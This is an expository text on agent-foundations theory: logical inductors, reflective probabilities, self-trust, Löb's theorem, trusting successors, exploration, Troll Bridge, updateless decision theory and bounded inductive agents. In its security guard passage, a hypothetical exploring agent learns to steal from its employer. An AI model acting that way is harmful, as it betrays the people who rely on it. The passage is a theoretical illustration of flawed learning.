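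Eisenstat's method draws sentences much as Demski's original method does, so it probably has the same difficulty with frequencies. A reasoner with this difficulty could see a million digits of π, a tenth of them sevens, and still have no particular reason to assign probability 1/10 to the next digit being a 7.

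## What can a logical inductor know about itself?

A logical inductor gives each sentence of arithmetic a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and revises its prices every day. Garrabrant and colleagues define it by means of an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and programs called traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of a set of axioms, and its proofs show which shares pay. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them, which would mean gaining without limit while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

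A program can produce such prices. Each day it considers a finite number of traders, each with a limited budget, and works out what they would order at different prices. It then sets prices at which their orders approximately cancel out.

Because the inductor is a program, some sentences of arithmetic describe its own prices. One of them is "on day 100, my price for this sentence is below 0.5", which is false if that price is 0.5 or higher and true otherwise. In 2013, three years before logical induction, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how a system of probabilities could handle such sentences.

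### A logic that describes its own probabilities

They wanted to get around a theorem, published by Alfred Tarski in 1936, that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a liar sentence, which is true exactly if it is not true. One standard response is to discuss truth only in a separate, richer language. Another is to treat the liar as neither true nor false, but MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the four authors' objection that many properties of real interest then become undefined too. They use probabilities instead.

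Let $P(\phi)$ be the probability that the system gives to the sentence $\phi$. To let sentences mention probabilities, the authors add a symbol to the language, which appears as $P(\text{'}\phi\text{'})$ inside a sentence. Ideally, the symbol would match the function exactly, so that for all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\phi) < b \;\Leftrightarrow\; P\bigl(a < P(\text{'}\phi\text{'}) < b\bigr) = 1.$$

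For instance, if $\phi$ has probability 0.7, the system is certain that this probability is between 0.6 and 0.8. But *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that no coherent probabilities meet this requirement. Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is below 1". If $G$ has probability below 1, the system is certain of that, and therefore gives $G$ probability 1. If $G$ has probability 1, the system is certain that the probability of $G$ is below 1, so by the requirement that probability must be below 1.

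Christiano and his co-authors keep only the arrow from left to right. Now let $G$ be "the probability of $G$ is below 0.3".

- If $G$ had a probability of 0.2, the system would be certain that the probability was below 0.3, so $G$ would have probability 1.
- If $G$ had a probability of 0.4, the system would be certain that the probability was above 0.3, so $G$ would have probability 0.
- If $G$ has a probability of exactly 0.3, there is no contradiction. The arrow makes the system certain that the probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not whether it is below 0.3.

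In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes the resulting belief as about a 30 percent chance that the system's probability for $G$ is slightly under 0.3 and a 70 percent chance that it is slightly over. This is consistent because $G$ is true only in the first case. The system's error about itself is infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any positive fraction.

The proof that such probabilities exist matches each coherent assignment of probabilities with the set of all assignments that give probability 1 to the correct intervals for the first assignment's probabilities. The proof needs an assignment that belongs to its own set, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also underlies reflective oracles, guarantees one.

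The theorem doesn't show how to calculate these probabilities, and no program could calculate them exactly, because no program can be coherent about arithmetic. Like any coherent reasoner, the system can be unsure about $G$ but not about a distant digit of π.

The system also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. According to the *Walkthrough*, giving probability 1 to the general statement of the principle leads to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses a sentence $\lambda$, defined as "$\lambda$ is not certain", to derive a similar contradiction from the principle that whatever is certain is certain to be certain.

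1. If $\lambda$ is certain, then by the principle it is certain that $\lambda$ is certain.
2. It is also certain that if $\lambda$ is certain, $\lambda$ is false. So $\lambda$ is certainly false, which contradicts its being certain.
3. This proves that $\lambda$ is not certain, which is just what $\lambda$ means. The system has now proved $\lambda$, and it is certain of whatever it proves, so $\lambda$ is certain after all.

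The last step requires the system to be certain of conclusions that depend on the principle. The principle could still be true of a system that doesn't use it as an axiom.

Yudkowsky warned that the result did not remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Logical induction provides computable probabilities that can describe themselves, though in a different way.

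### Introspection

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts logical induction with logics that have a special symbol for knowledge or belief. A logical inductor needs no such symbol, because a sentence can describe the inductor's program and the prices that the program will output.

The introspection theorem in *Logical Induction* is about a sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ that a program can list efficiently, one for each day. Let $P_n$ be the inductor's prices on day $n$. Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be bounds that one can calculate efficiently from the prices so far, and let $B_n$ be the sentence "$a_n < P_n(\phi_n) < b_n$". For any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero, there are errors $\varepsilon_n$ that also shrink to zero, such that on every day

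$$P_n(\phi_n) \in (a_n + \delta_n,\; b_n - \delta_n) \;\Rightarrow\; P_n(B_n) > 1 - \varepsilon_n,$$

$$P_n(\phi_n) \notin (a_n - \delta_n,\; b_n + \delta_n) \;\Rightarrow\; P_n(B_n) < \varepsilon_n.$$

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8, and the margin has shrunk to 0.01. If the inductor's price for $\phi_n$ is 0.7, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that the price is within the bounds. If the price is 0.5, it assigns that claim a probability near 0. If the price is 0.605, the theorem doesn't apply, because the price is within 0.01 of the lower bound.

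The reason is that traders could exploit an inductor that kept misjudging its own prices. Suppose the price of $\phi_n$ is 0.7, but a share that pays a dollar if $B_n$ is true costs 50 cents. Traders can respond to the day's prices, so one buys the share. Eventually the theorem prover proves what the inductor's program did on day $n$, and the share pays a dollar. If the inductor made this mistake on infinitely many days, the trader's profit would grow without limit. The margins are necessary because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot change its orders abruptly at a sharp boundary.

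The inductor's estimate of its own price is also right on average. If $E_n$ stands for the value it expects on day $n$, and $\approx_n$ means that the difference between two quantities tends to zero as $n$ grows, then

$$P_n(\phi_n) \approx_n E_n\bigl(\text{"}P_n(\phi_n)\text{"}\bigr).$$

### A sentence about its own price

The diagonal lemma supplies a paradoxical sentence for each day. Let $\chi_n$ be "on day $n$, my price for this sentence is below $p$", for some fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call their result paradox resistance:

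$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \chi_n \leftrightarrow \bigl(P_n(\chi_n) < p\bigr) \text{ for all } n, \text{ then } \lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\chi_n) = p.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the theorem prover's set of axioms, such as PA. Each day has its own sentence, and the limit is taken over the price of each sentence on its own day. After that day, anyone can settle the sentence by rerunning the inductor's program, and its price then moves toward 0 or 1.

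Let $p$ be 0.5. If the price were 0.4 on infinitely many days, $\chi_n$ would be true on each of them, and a trader could keep buying shares for 40 cents each that pay out a dollar. If the price were 0.6, $\chi_n$ would be false, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for 60 cents each. A trader could exploit any price that stays a fixed distance from 0.5 in the same way, so the distance must shrink to zero.

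At a price of 0.4999 the sentence is true, so a buyer gains about 50 cents a share, and at 0.5001 it is false, so a seller gains about as much. To profit from even this tiny gap, a trader has to buy when the price is below 0.5 and sell when it is above, but its own orders help determine which side the price is on.

Suppose the market has a single trader, who buys one share at any price up to 0.49 and sells one at any price of 0.51 or more. Between those prices, its order changes steadily from buying to selling, so at price $x$ it orders $100(0.5 - x)$ shares. The inductor receives this strategy as input before setting the price, and it sets the price at 0.5, where the trader orders nothing. A steeper change wouldn't help the trader, because its order would still pass through zero at 0.5.

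Now add a second trader, who has noticed some pattern and is convinced that today's sentence is true. It orders 0.2 shares at any price. The two orders cancel when

$$100(0.5 - x) + 0.2 = 0, \quad \text{so } x = 0.502.$$

At that price, the sentence is false. The second trader loses about 10 cents to the first, and the inductor loses nothing. The second trader's own buying made its prediction wrong. If it keeps trading this way, it will run out of money and stop affecting the price.

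If a trader could switch suddenly from buying at prices below 0.5 to selling at 0.5 or above, no price the inductor set would balance the trader's orders. Garrabrant and colleagues consider something like continuity strictly necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself.

For other values of $p$, the fraction of the sentences that are true roughly matches their prices. If $p$ is 0.8, the fraction true so far keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 percent. The price is slightly below 0.8 on most days and at or slightly above it on the others, with no bias that an efficient trader could exploit.

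A reflective oracle also responds to a liar with a probability of one half, as Fallenstein and colleagues showed, but it does so by tossing a coin, so before the toss there is no fact about what its answer will be. A logical inductor can be entirely deterministic. Its price on day $n$ is definitely on one side of 0.5, and the side looks random only to traders without enough computing power to work it out.

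| | Response to "my probability for this is below 0.5" | What remains uncertain | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic of 2013 | Exactly 0.5 | Whether the probability is infinitesimally below 0.5 | No |
| Reflective oracle | A fair coin toss | How the coin will land | Only by successive guesses that converge |
| Logical inductor | Prices that tend to 0.5 | Which side of 0.5 the day's price is on | Yes |

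All three rely on a fixed-point theorem. The logic and the oracle must handle infinitely many questions at once, while the inductor only has to approximately balance the orders for finitely many sentences each day, so a program can find suitable prices by brute force.

### Trusting later prices

Probability theory already requires some trust in one's later beliefs. Suppose a detective thinks she has an even chance of finding a fingerprint tomorrow. If she finds it, she will be 90 percent sure that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, and if she doesn't, she will be 30 percent sure. Her confidence today should equal her expected confidence tomorrow, which is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. If she expected to be more confident on average tomorrow, she should be more confident already.

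Logical inductors learn to meet a similar condition, even though their beliefs also change because they have had longer to think. Let $f(n)$ be a later day, such as day $2n$. Then

$$P_n(\phi_n) \approx_n E_n\bigl(\text{"}P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{"}\bigr).$$

This is little evidence that the later price will be accurate. An agent that planned to replace its beliefs with random numbers could also meet the condition if the numbers had the right average. To trust its later self, an agent should also treat a high later probability as evidence that the claim is true.

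The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict version of this idea, the Principle of Reflection, in 1984. Under this principle, your present probability for a claim, conditional on your probability for it being $r$ at some later time, should also be $r$. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) argues that the principle is false.

The paradoxical sentences show why a logical inductor shouldn't follow it exactly. Let $\phi_n$ be "my price for this sentence on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5". On the supposition that the price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so its probability should be 0 and not 0.5. The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues avoids this problem by using a gradual threshold:

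$$E_n\bigl(\text{"}\mathbb{1}(\phi_n) \cdot I_n\text{"}\bigr) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n \cdot E_n\bigl(\text{"}I_n\text{"}\bigr), \qquad I_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n\bigr).$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. The indicator $I_n$ is 0 if the later price is at most $p_n$ and 1 if it is more than $\delta_n$ above $p_n$, and it rises steadily in between. The sign $\gtrsim_n$ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Ignoring the gradual threshold, one can read the theorem as

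$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p.$$

Suppose the inductor gives a claim a probability of 0.25 today, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this probability will be above 0.95 on day $2n$. By the theorem, it must give a probability of at least about $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$ to the claim being true and the later probability being this high. So although it doubts the claim today, it is at least about 95 percent sure of the claim conditional on later giving it a probability above 0.95.

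With the gradual threshold, the inductor can still expect to do better than its later self on paradoxical sentences. Its probability for $\phi_n$ is very low given that the later price will be exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5.

The guarantee is weak when the inductor assigns a very low probability to a high later price. The theorem allows an error that shrinks as $n$ grows, but the probability of a high later price may shrink too. If both are one in a million, the inductor could assign zero probability to the claim being true when its later price is high.

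### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusts its later proofs ends up proving everything, and an agent that trusts its later prices may seem to make the same mistake.

The self-trust theorem implies that the inductor gives $\phi_n$ a probability of at least about 95 percent, conditional on its price for $\phi_n$ on day $2n$ being above 0.95. The theorem doesn't require the inductor to prove that whatever it comes to believe is true. The inductor doesn't accept the rule "If my price on day $2n$ is above 0.95, then $\phi_n$" for every claim, and it would be wrong to, because some claims with a price of 0.96 are false.

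The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $\psi$, "if this sentence is provable, then $P$". Suppose we replace "provable" with a high price and let $P$ be the falsehood $0 = 1$. The sentence $\psi_n$ is then "if the inductor's price for $\psi_n$ on day $n$ is at least 0.95, then $0 = 1$". Since $0 = 1$ is false, this is equivalent to "the inductor's price for $\psi_n$ on day $n$ is below 0.95", which is the paradoxical sentence with $p = 0.95$. By paradox resistance, its price tends to 0.95, while the price of $0 = 1$ tends to 0. In Löb's argument, PA proves $\psi$ and then proves that $\psi$ is provable, which leads to $P$. A price close to 0.95 doesn't prove $\psi_n$, so the same argument can't be used to derive $0 = 1$.

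### Believing that one's axioms are consistent

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents PA from proving its own consistency, but a logical inductor that uses PA can still come to believe something close to it. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows,

$$P_n\bigl(\text{"no proof from } \Gamma \text{ of at most } f(n) \text{ symbols ends in a contradiction"}\bigr) \approx_n 1,$$

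provided that $\Gamma$ is in fact consistent. If $f(n)$ is $10^{10^n}$, the sentence for day 5 covers all proofs of up to $10^{100{,}000}$ symbols, far more than any physical computer could check.

The same theorem holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including one stronger than $\Gamma$. For example, an inductor that uses PA can learn to trust finite proofs in ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, which is strong enough to prove that PA is consistent.

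Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two results are unimpressive on their own, because a program could achieve both by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But that program might treat an inconsistent theory as consistent for a very long time. By contrast, for any efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day $n$ to "the $n$th theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are much too long to find by day $n$.

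But the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent in general. PA can neither prove nor refute this claim, and a logical inductor's probability for any such sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which need not be high. The inductor may be nearly certain, for every $f$ one can name, that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to $f(n)$ symbols, and still assign a probability of only 0.3 to PA's consistency. Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that any reasoner that meets their other three conditions must fail to generalise in this way.

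A logical inductor that remains uncertain about a claim can adopt it later. Conditioning the inductor on a sentence that its axioms don't refute produces another logical inductor, with that sentence as an extra axiom. Someone who accepts that PA is consistent can therefore condition an inductor that uses PA on that claim to get one that uses PA+1, which is PA plus the statement that PA is consistent.

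Believing in a theory's consistency is also different from believing its theorems. If PA is consistent, then PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent, because PA can't refute that axiom. The inductor learns that finite proofs in this extended theory don't lead to contradictions, even though the added axiom is false.

### From trust to a successor

An agent considering a successor needs to know whether the successor's actions will be safe. Suppose the successor acts on proofs from a consistent theory at least as strong as PA, and consider the claim "if the theory proves in at most $n$ symbols that action $n$ never leads to a disaster, then the action leads to no disaster within $f(n)$ steps". In a computable world, each such claim is true because the theory is consistent, for the same reason that an agent with PA+1 could trust PA's proofs about safety. A finite calculation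 can also confirm each claim. A logical inductor learns to believe any list of theorems that can be generated efficiently, so it gives these claims probabilities that tend to 1. It can therefore have a limited form of trust in a successor, even one with the agent's own axioms or stronger ones.

It is hard to know when the inductor has learned this, because no program can calculate in general how many days its prices will take to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so one that gave every paradoxical sentence a price of 0.99 for its first billion days would still satisfy all the theorems above. The theorems are also about sequences of sentences, so they guarantee nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day.

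The self-trust theorem applies only to the inductor's own later prices. If an agent replaces its inductor with a program that reasons differently, the theorem gives it no reason to trust the replacement. Even if the successor runs the same inductor, the theorem covers only the accuracy of its beliefs, and an agent with accurate beliefs can still act badly or pursue a different goal.

A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows how an agent can know its own probabilities and still choose badly. Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is below 0.1". Action A pays 10 if $G$ is false and 0 if $G$ is true, while action B always pays 5. The 2013 system gives $G$ a probability of 0.1, so A has an expected payoff of 9. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the reflection principle doesn't limit the agent's beliefs conditional on choosing A. The agent may then give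 $G$ a conditional probability above one half, value A at less than 5, and choose B as it predicted.

The self-trust theorem also doesn't guarantee that errors shrink uniformly, which *Tiling Without Omniscience* requires for a chain of successors. It covers each sequence of claims separately, and the error may shrink much more slowly for some sequences than for others. An agent relying on the theorem would still need a way to bound its errors on the claims about its successor before switching the successor on.

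## Can an agent act on logically uncertain beliefs?

An agent that runs a logical inductor can estimate what its actions are worth before it can prove anything about them. In the simplest design, the agent estimates its reward conditional on each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If $A_n$ is its action on day $n$, $U_n$ is its reward and $E_n$ is the inductor's expectation that day, then

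$$A_n = \arg\max_a\; E_n(U_n \mid A_n = a).$$

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out that this design fails because the agent has no sound way to judge the actions it doesn't take. The inductor's prices come from traders, programs that bet on sentences. Its conditional estimates come from conditional bets, which the market cancels if the condition is false.

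In the five-and-ten problem, let the five be worth 0.5 and the ten be worth 1. Suppose a trader with most of the market's money bets that the reward will be 0.5 if the agent takes the five and 0 if it takes the ten. The agent takes the five. The trader was right about the five, and the market cancels the bet about the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Other traders may know what the ten is worth, but the market cancels their bets too, so they never earn enough money to change the price. The agent can keep taking the five forever, even though its inductor satisfies the definition of a logical inductor.

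A lack of evidence is enough to cause this mistake, even without Löb's theorem. Making the inductor respect short proofs could correct it in such a simple universe, since there is a short proof that taking the ten yields 1. But that doesn't help an agent that has to learn from experience what its actions yield.

### Experiments the agent cannot foresee

One remedy is to force the agent to take every action occasionally. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of a forced experiment. If the agent must take the ten on one day in a hundred, the market settles the bets about the ten on those days. The trader who bet that the ten pays nothing loses money each time and eventually runs out.

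The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to experiment. If it could, it might believe that taking the ten yields 1 on days when it is forced to experiment and 0 on all other days. Every experiment would confirm what it believes about experiment days, but nothing would test what it believes about the other days.

A logical inductor can provide this unpredictability without a random device. Suppose the agent prefers the five but takes the ten whenever it assigns "I take the ten today" a probability below 0.01. The sentence is then true exactly when its probability is below 0.01, and logical inductors can handle paradoxical sentences of this kind. The probability tends to 0.01, and the agent takes the ten on roughly one day in a hundred, with no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. Once the agent has learned that the ten is better, it experiments with the five instead.

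If some actions are dangerous, an agent that explores will sometimes take them. A self-driving car that tried each manoeuvre one time in a hundred would soon crash. Exploration is also useful only if the agent faces similar choices often enough to learn from its experiments.

### The security guard

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from safe, frequent experiments. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code, wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. Stealing as an experiment may pay off, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly. The agent may then conclude that stealing is a good policy, although an agent with that policy wouldn't get the job.

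Suppose the guard's daily wage is 100 times the employer's probability that the guard will be honest that day, and that stealing adds 10. The employer can predict the guard as well as the guard can predict itself, but neither can foresee the experiments, which happen on one day in a hundred.

| | Employer's probability of honesty | Reward on an honest day | Reward on a day with a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
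| Guard is usually honest | 0.99 | 99 | 109 |
| Guard usually steals | 0.01 | 1 | 11 |

Whatever the guard usually does, its experiments show that stealing adds 10, so it learns to steal and ends up with about 11 a day instead of about 99. The experiments correctly measure what a theft adds when the employer didn't expect it, but not how a habit of stealing affects the wage, because the wage depends on the forecast and a surprise theft doesn't change the forecast.

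Demski and Garrabrant note that problems of this type seem to involve another part of the world that behaves like the agent, such as a copy or a good model of it. For example, if an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma does whatever it predicts the agent will do, it won't predict the agent's experiments with defecting, so those experiments will pay off. The agent will then learn to defect, and the opponent will learn to predict this and defect too.

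### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which an agent can reach its destination by crossing a bridge or wading through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10 and wading is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge, and that outcome is worth −10. Demski, who wrote up the problem, credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of each action's value and takes the action with the highest value it can prove.

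1. Suppose PA proves "if I cross, the bridge explodes".
2. Suppose I cross anyway. My program lets me do that only if I have also found a proof that crossing has a better result.
3. The two proofs together show that I don't cross. But I do cross, and PA can prove this by following my program, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
5. So if "if I cross, the bridge explodes" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

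The agent finds this proof and wades through the stream. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, since the agent can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But he is troubled by the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed, as though walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* finds the agent's reasoning sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski replies by analogy that a chess player should work out where a move leads before calling it a blunder. If she assumes that only a bad player would make the move, and so expects to play badly afterwards, she may reject a good move that looks insane only because she never makes it.

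The fault is more serious in an agent that uses probabilities, since such an agent should be able to take a calculated risk. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses. This is a version of the rule that made agents do what they had proved they wouldn't do. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and wades if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the probability-0 rule makes the agent cross.

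Suppose again that PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent then values crossing at −10, so it would cross only because of the special rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent is certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it never crosses.

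The size of the loss from an explosion does not affect the agent's decision. If the loss were only 0.000001, refusing to cross would make sense only if the probability of an explosion were above about 99.99999 percent. Yet the agent refuses no matter how unlikely it thinks the special rule is to apply.

Forced exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can count experimenting as another bad reason to cross and blow up the bridge whenever the agent explores. According to Demski, a logical-inductor agent that explores might cross successfully for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof of this claim, which seems to depend on how quickly the inductor accepts newly proved sentences. If a wealthy trader who favours crossing could keep the proved sentence's price down for a while, the agent might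 still cross for an ordinary reason, and the argument would fail.

An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs could also fail to cross, if every trial crossing ended in an explosion. But it would cross if it started out confident enough that crossing was a good idea. Starting out confident doesn't help the logical agents, because they are bound to find the proof.

All these versions have a rule that makes the agent do what it expects not to do. Without such a rule, the agent is vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common. He suggests that avoiding both problems may require a full account of action counterfactuals, but he also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard.

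### Choosing a policy in advance

The security guard would do better if it chose a policy before the interview and stuck to it. Updateless decision theory generalises this idea. An agent that follows it does whatever its earlier self would have committed to, even after learning something that makes another action look better.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she has a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. Before the draw, she should therefore commit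 to hiding the card. An updateless agent still hides the card after seeing that it is low, although showing it would then save the agent 25 cents.

This requires an earlier self who could foresee the situation. A Bayesian's prior already contains every possibility, so the agent can use it to work out which policy would have been best. An embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all of the agent's decisions.

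With logical uncertainty, it isn't clear which earlier self the agent should consult. Suppose a reliable predictor offers a deal about a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, the agent must decide whether to pay a dollar. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent ten dollars, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Before calculating the digit, the agent should prefer a policy of paying, which is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.5$ dollars on average. Once it has worked out that the digit is even, paying gains it nothing. To follow the policy anyway, it has to consult a past self that didn't yet know the digit but already understood the deal and the predictor. A logical inductor's early prices may be uninformative, while its later prices may already reflect the digit. No one has found a general rule for choosing a moment in between, or shown that a suitable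 moment always exists.

Wyeth reports that the best proposals of this kind in 2025 were claimed to outperform every polynomial-time method, but took exponential time themselves. A method that takes $2^n$ steps on a problem of size $n$ needs over a thousand steps at size 10 and about $10^{30}$ at size 100. He expects a proper solution to be hard to find because it seems to require much of computational complexity theory.

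### Testing hypotheses by what they promise

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, the agent doesn't estimate the reward of actions it doesn't take. It faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite list of options, and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it chooses. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates that option's reward. A hypothesis is a program that does the same. Its choice is called a recommendation and its estimate a promise.

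They call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If $\alpha_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward it gets, then

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha_t - r_t) \;\leq\; 0.$$

The second condition concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often. The agent has to test such a hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$. It can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the record of these tests,

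$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \leq T} (r_t - h_t),$$

goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. Here $h_t$ is the hypothesis's promise.

These conditions prevent the mistake that the cancelled bets allowed. Consider the hypothesis "take the ten and expect 1". An agent that always takes the five can't estimate more than 0.5 on average without overestimating, so this hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent does. The agent therefore has to test it, and each test yields exactly the predicted 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can't keep rejecting a hypothesis with that record, so it must eventually raise its own estimate to 1. Since it must not overestimate, it must also earn 1 on average, so it must almost always take the ten.

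The conditions also produce sensible bets on π. In round $t$, let the agent choose between a ticket that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π and a sure payment $x_t$. One hypothesis always takes the sure payment and promises $x_t$, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another always takes the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, so its estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for every promise below 0.5. To earn as much as it estimates on average, the agent has to take the ticket when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above, except in a vanishing fraction of rounds.

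Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an offer that depends on the agent's own choice. Option $a_0$ pays one half. Option $a_1$ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$, and otherwise pays 0. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose and would prefer the other one, so no such agent can choose optimally. A boundedly rational inductive agent, however, learns to take $a_0$, because whenever it tests a hypothesis that $a_1$ will pay more than one half, it takes $a_1$ and receives 0.

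### An auction for control

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction.

1. In each round, every hypothesis bids its promise, but no more than its current wealth.
2. The highest bidder controls the agent's choice and estimate for that round. It pays its bid and receives the reward.
3. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. For instance, hypothesis $i$ may receive $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$.

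The total allowance in a round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis's own allowance adds up to infinity over time. A hypothesis that makes false promises loses its wealth, but is tested again once its allowance has built up enough for another winning bid. In the first million rounds, the first hypothesis on the list receives about 14.4 in total. If it keeps promising 1 and earning 0, and has to outbid a rival that accurately promises one half, it can win fewer than 30 auctions in that time. The agent therefore experiments less and less often, whereas epsilon-exploration experiments at a constant rate.

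The agent needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. If the hypotheses can take a number of steps proportional to $g(t)$ in round $t$, the auction needs about $g(t)$ times a factor that grows without limit, but can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no such agent can run within the hypotheses' own limit. AIXI also needs more computing power than its hypotheses, but the gap is larger because AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are computable.

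In Newcomb-like problems, where the environment predicts the agent's choice, these agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends. Two of them can learn to cooperate when they repeatedly play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each considering only the current round. The conditions allow both agents to defect in the same test rounds, and a hypothesis that promises a high reward for defecting will then fail its tests. But the theorem doesn't imply that they will cooperate, because it covers any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself.

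The security guard's problem remains if the employer can't foresee the agent's tests. A hypothesis that recommends stealing and promises more than the honest wage will then pass the tests, and the agent has to follow it. But the auction is deterministic, so a sufficiently powerful employer could foresee each test by running the agent's program. The wage would then be low on exactly the days of the tests, and the hypothesis would fail.

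The theory is meant to do less than logical induction. It covers only the reward in the current round, so it is unsuitable for an agent whose choices have lasting effects. It also provides estimates of reward but not a consistent set of beliefs about the world. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger conditions could supply such beliefs.

### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

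Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, and can describe one aspect of the world while leaving the rest open. In the environment that copies the agent's actions, for example, one such hypothesis contains every distribution in which the percept matches the action. This hypothesis doesn't have to forecast the agent's actions, a requirement that caused joint AIXI's difficulties.

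The agent chooses a policy by its worst case. If $\Psi(\pi)$ is the set of distributions that the agent considers possible under policy $\pi$, and $f$ is the total reward, it chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \inf_{\mu \in \Psi(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

If the true world is in the set, the policy earns at least this worst-case value on average. The agent therefore needs only constraints that the world satisfies, not a complete description of the world. But weak constraints may guarantee very little, and the guarantee disappears if the world violates all the constraints the agent considers.

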